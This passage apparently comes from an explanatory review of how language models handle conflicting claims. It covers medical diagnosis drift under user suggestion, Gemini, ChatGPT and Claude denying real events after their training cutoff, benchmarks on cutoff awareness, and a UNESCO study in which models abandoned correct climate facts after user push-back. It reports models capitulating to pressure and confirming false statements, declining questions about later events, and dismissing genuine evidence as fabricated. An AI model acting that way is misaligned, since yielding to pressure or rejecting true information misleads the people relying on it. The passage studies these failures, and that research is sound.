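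The ratio doesn't distinguish between accepting the wrong suggestion and refuting it. If a model writes that the patient does not have Hashimoto's thyroiditis and gives its reasons, all the thyroid terms count as wrong. Claude Haiku's 0.52 therefore understates its resistance. The ratio also counts following instructions as drift, because a model told to discuss hormones at every step will use hormonal terms whatever it concludes. The study used only ten invented cases and an obviously wrong suggestion, so it shows that such drift can happen, but not how often it would in a clinic.

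*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) proposes a prompt against this kind of error. The prompt tells the model to change a diagnosis only if new clinical facts disprove it, not because a user claims to be a chief doctor or threatens a lawsuit. This is a sensible way to separate evidence from pressure, but the model has to take the user's word for any new facts. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiments, instructions to resist users also made models less responsive to credible sources.

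### Denying events after the training cutoff

A model can also make the opposite error and reject a true claim because it conflicts with what the model learned. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* describes a well-known example. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the model repeatedly responded that the year was still 2024, the last year in its training data. When he gave it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it responded that they were fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation.

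Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini found the same news and replied, "My internal clock was wrong," according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Gemini received largely the same facts both times, first from a user and then from a search. This fits the finding that a source's apparent authority affects whether models accept a claim. The search also returned a lot of consistent material at once, which may have mattered as much.

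The previous version had a similar problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that the model gave dates such as May 24, 2024 as the current date. One reply pointed out that a language model has no clock and can get the date only from its prompt or a tool.

News events can produce the same reaction. Hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. According to its article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that the user had mixed up real events that people describe misleadingly online. Claude also first said that the event hadn't happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, but then searched the web and summarised the news correctly.

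*Wired* said the wrong answers were expected because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they* questions this explanation. A cutoff explains why a model doesn't know about an event, but not why it denies that the event happened. Claude's cutoff was also long past, but a search was enough to correct its answers.

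In the Maduro case, unlike the usual conflict, the model had no contradicting fact in memory, only no record of the event. Whether the missing record is evidence against the event depends on when the model assumes the question was asked. Suppose the user's report leaves the odds that the event happened at 1 to 1. If the event had occurred before the cutoff, the training data would almost certainly have mentioned it, so the chance of finding no record might be 2%. The missing record then lowers the odds to about 1 to 50. For an event dated after the cutoff, the model would have no record either way, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1. A model that treats its cutoff as the present will therefore reject true news, using reasoning that would be sound if it had the date right.

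Measurements suggest that models have a poor sense of their own cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asks models about dated events to find the date after which their answers get worse. For Grok-4 this was late 2024, which matches the cutoff that its developer, xAI, gives. When asked directly, Grok-4 put its cutoff at November 2023, about a year too early. It also increasingly declined to answer questions about later events, which *LLMLagBench* describes as typical of models that have learned to refuse questions about anything after a declared cutoff.

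The facts a model recalls may point to an even earlier date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested models on the latest winner or host of recurring events. Naming PyeongChang as the Winter Olympics host, for example, implies a year between 2018 and 2021. The base OLMo 2 models, with data up to about 2023, gave a real but outdated answer to 81% of the prompts and a current one to only 4%, probably because older winners have had more time to accumulate mentions in the training text. After supervised fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and were more often current when they did answer, so part of the problem was in how they used what they had learned.

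These anecdotes don't show how often models reject true news, and controlled tests suggest that rejection isn't their usual response. In Lai and Huang's experiments, GPT-5.1 usually adopted false answers about events after its cutoff when a passage contained them. A model that doesn't know about an event can therefore deny it in a chat but accept it when the claim is in a document. The prompts differ in the source of the claim, how surprising it is, and whether the model is instructed to use the text. No study has yet separated these influences.

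Reminding a model of the date could help it accept recent news, but it would not help it accept other corrections, such as those Opus 5 resists on multiple-choice questions.

### False claims in deployed chatbots

Systems that search the web can avoid outdated answers, but they can also retrieve false documents. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about stories it had found to be false. One Gemini model correctly denied a report that Prince William had challenged London's mayor, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its corrections, some answers had improved, but errors remained.

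Users can also introduce the false claim. UNESCO and University College London presented a report on this at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026), the report covered up to 33 leading models, 13 languages, nine sets of climate and environmental data, and 656 questions about policy. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, so they started with the right answer for most of these facts.

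The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 of the models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), they started with simple disagreement and moved on to claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, but Global Issues reports this of only some models.

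About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the user's first objection. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all answers. If the fall in accuracy consists of these changes, the first objection lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points and all the later pressure lowered it by only another 6 or 7.

This timing helps explain the errors. A model that follows fabricated evidence may be updating on information it can't check, and a better way of judging sources could help. A bare objection contains hardly any information about the climate, so giving in to one looks more like the compliance that Yao and colleagues found after post-training. Heath quotes the report's lead author, Leona Verdadero of UNESCO, as saying that AI "will be pushed to align with the users' preference", but a model's answers alone can't establish that this is why it gives in.

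The same models did worse when they had to reason about evidence. The strongest correctly judged whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim 71% to 77% of the time. When models had to predict whether the combined effect of two climate policies would be greater than, less than or equal to the sum of their separate effects, their average accuracy was 33.8%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy also fell from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili. No user disputed the answers in these tests, so the mistakes were not caused by models giving in to pressure.
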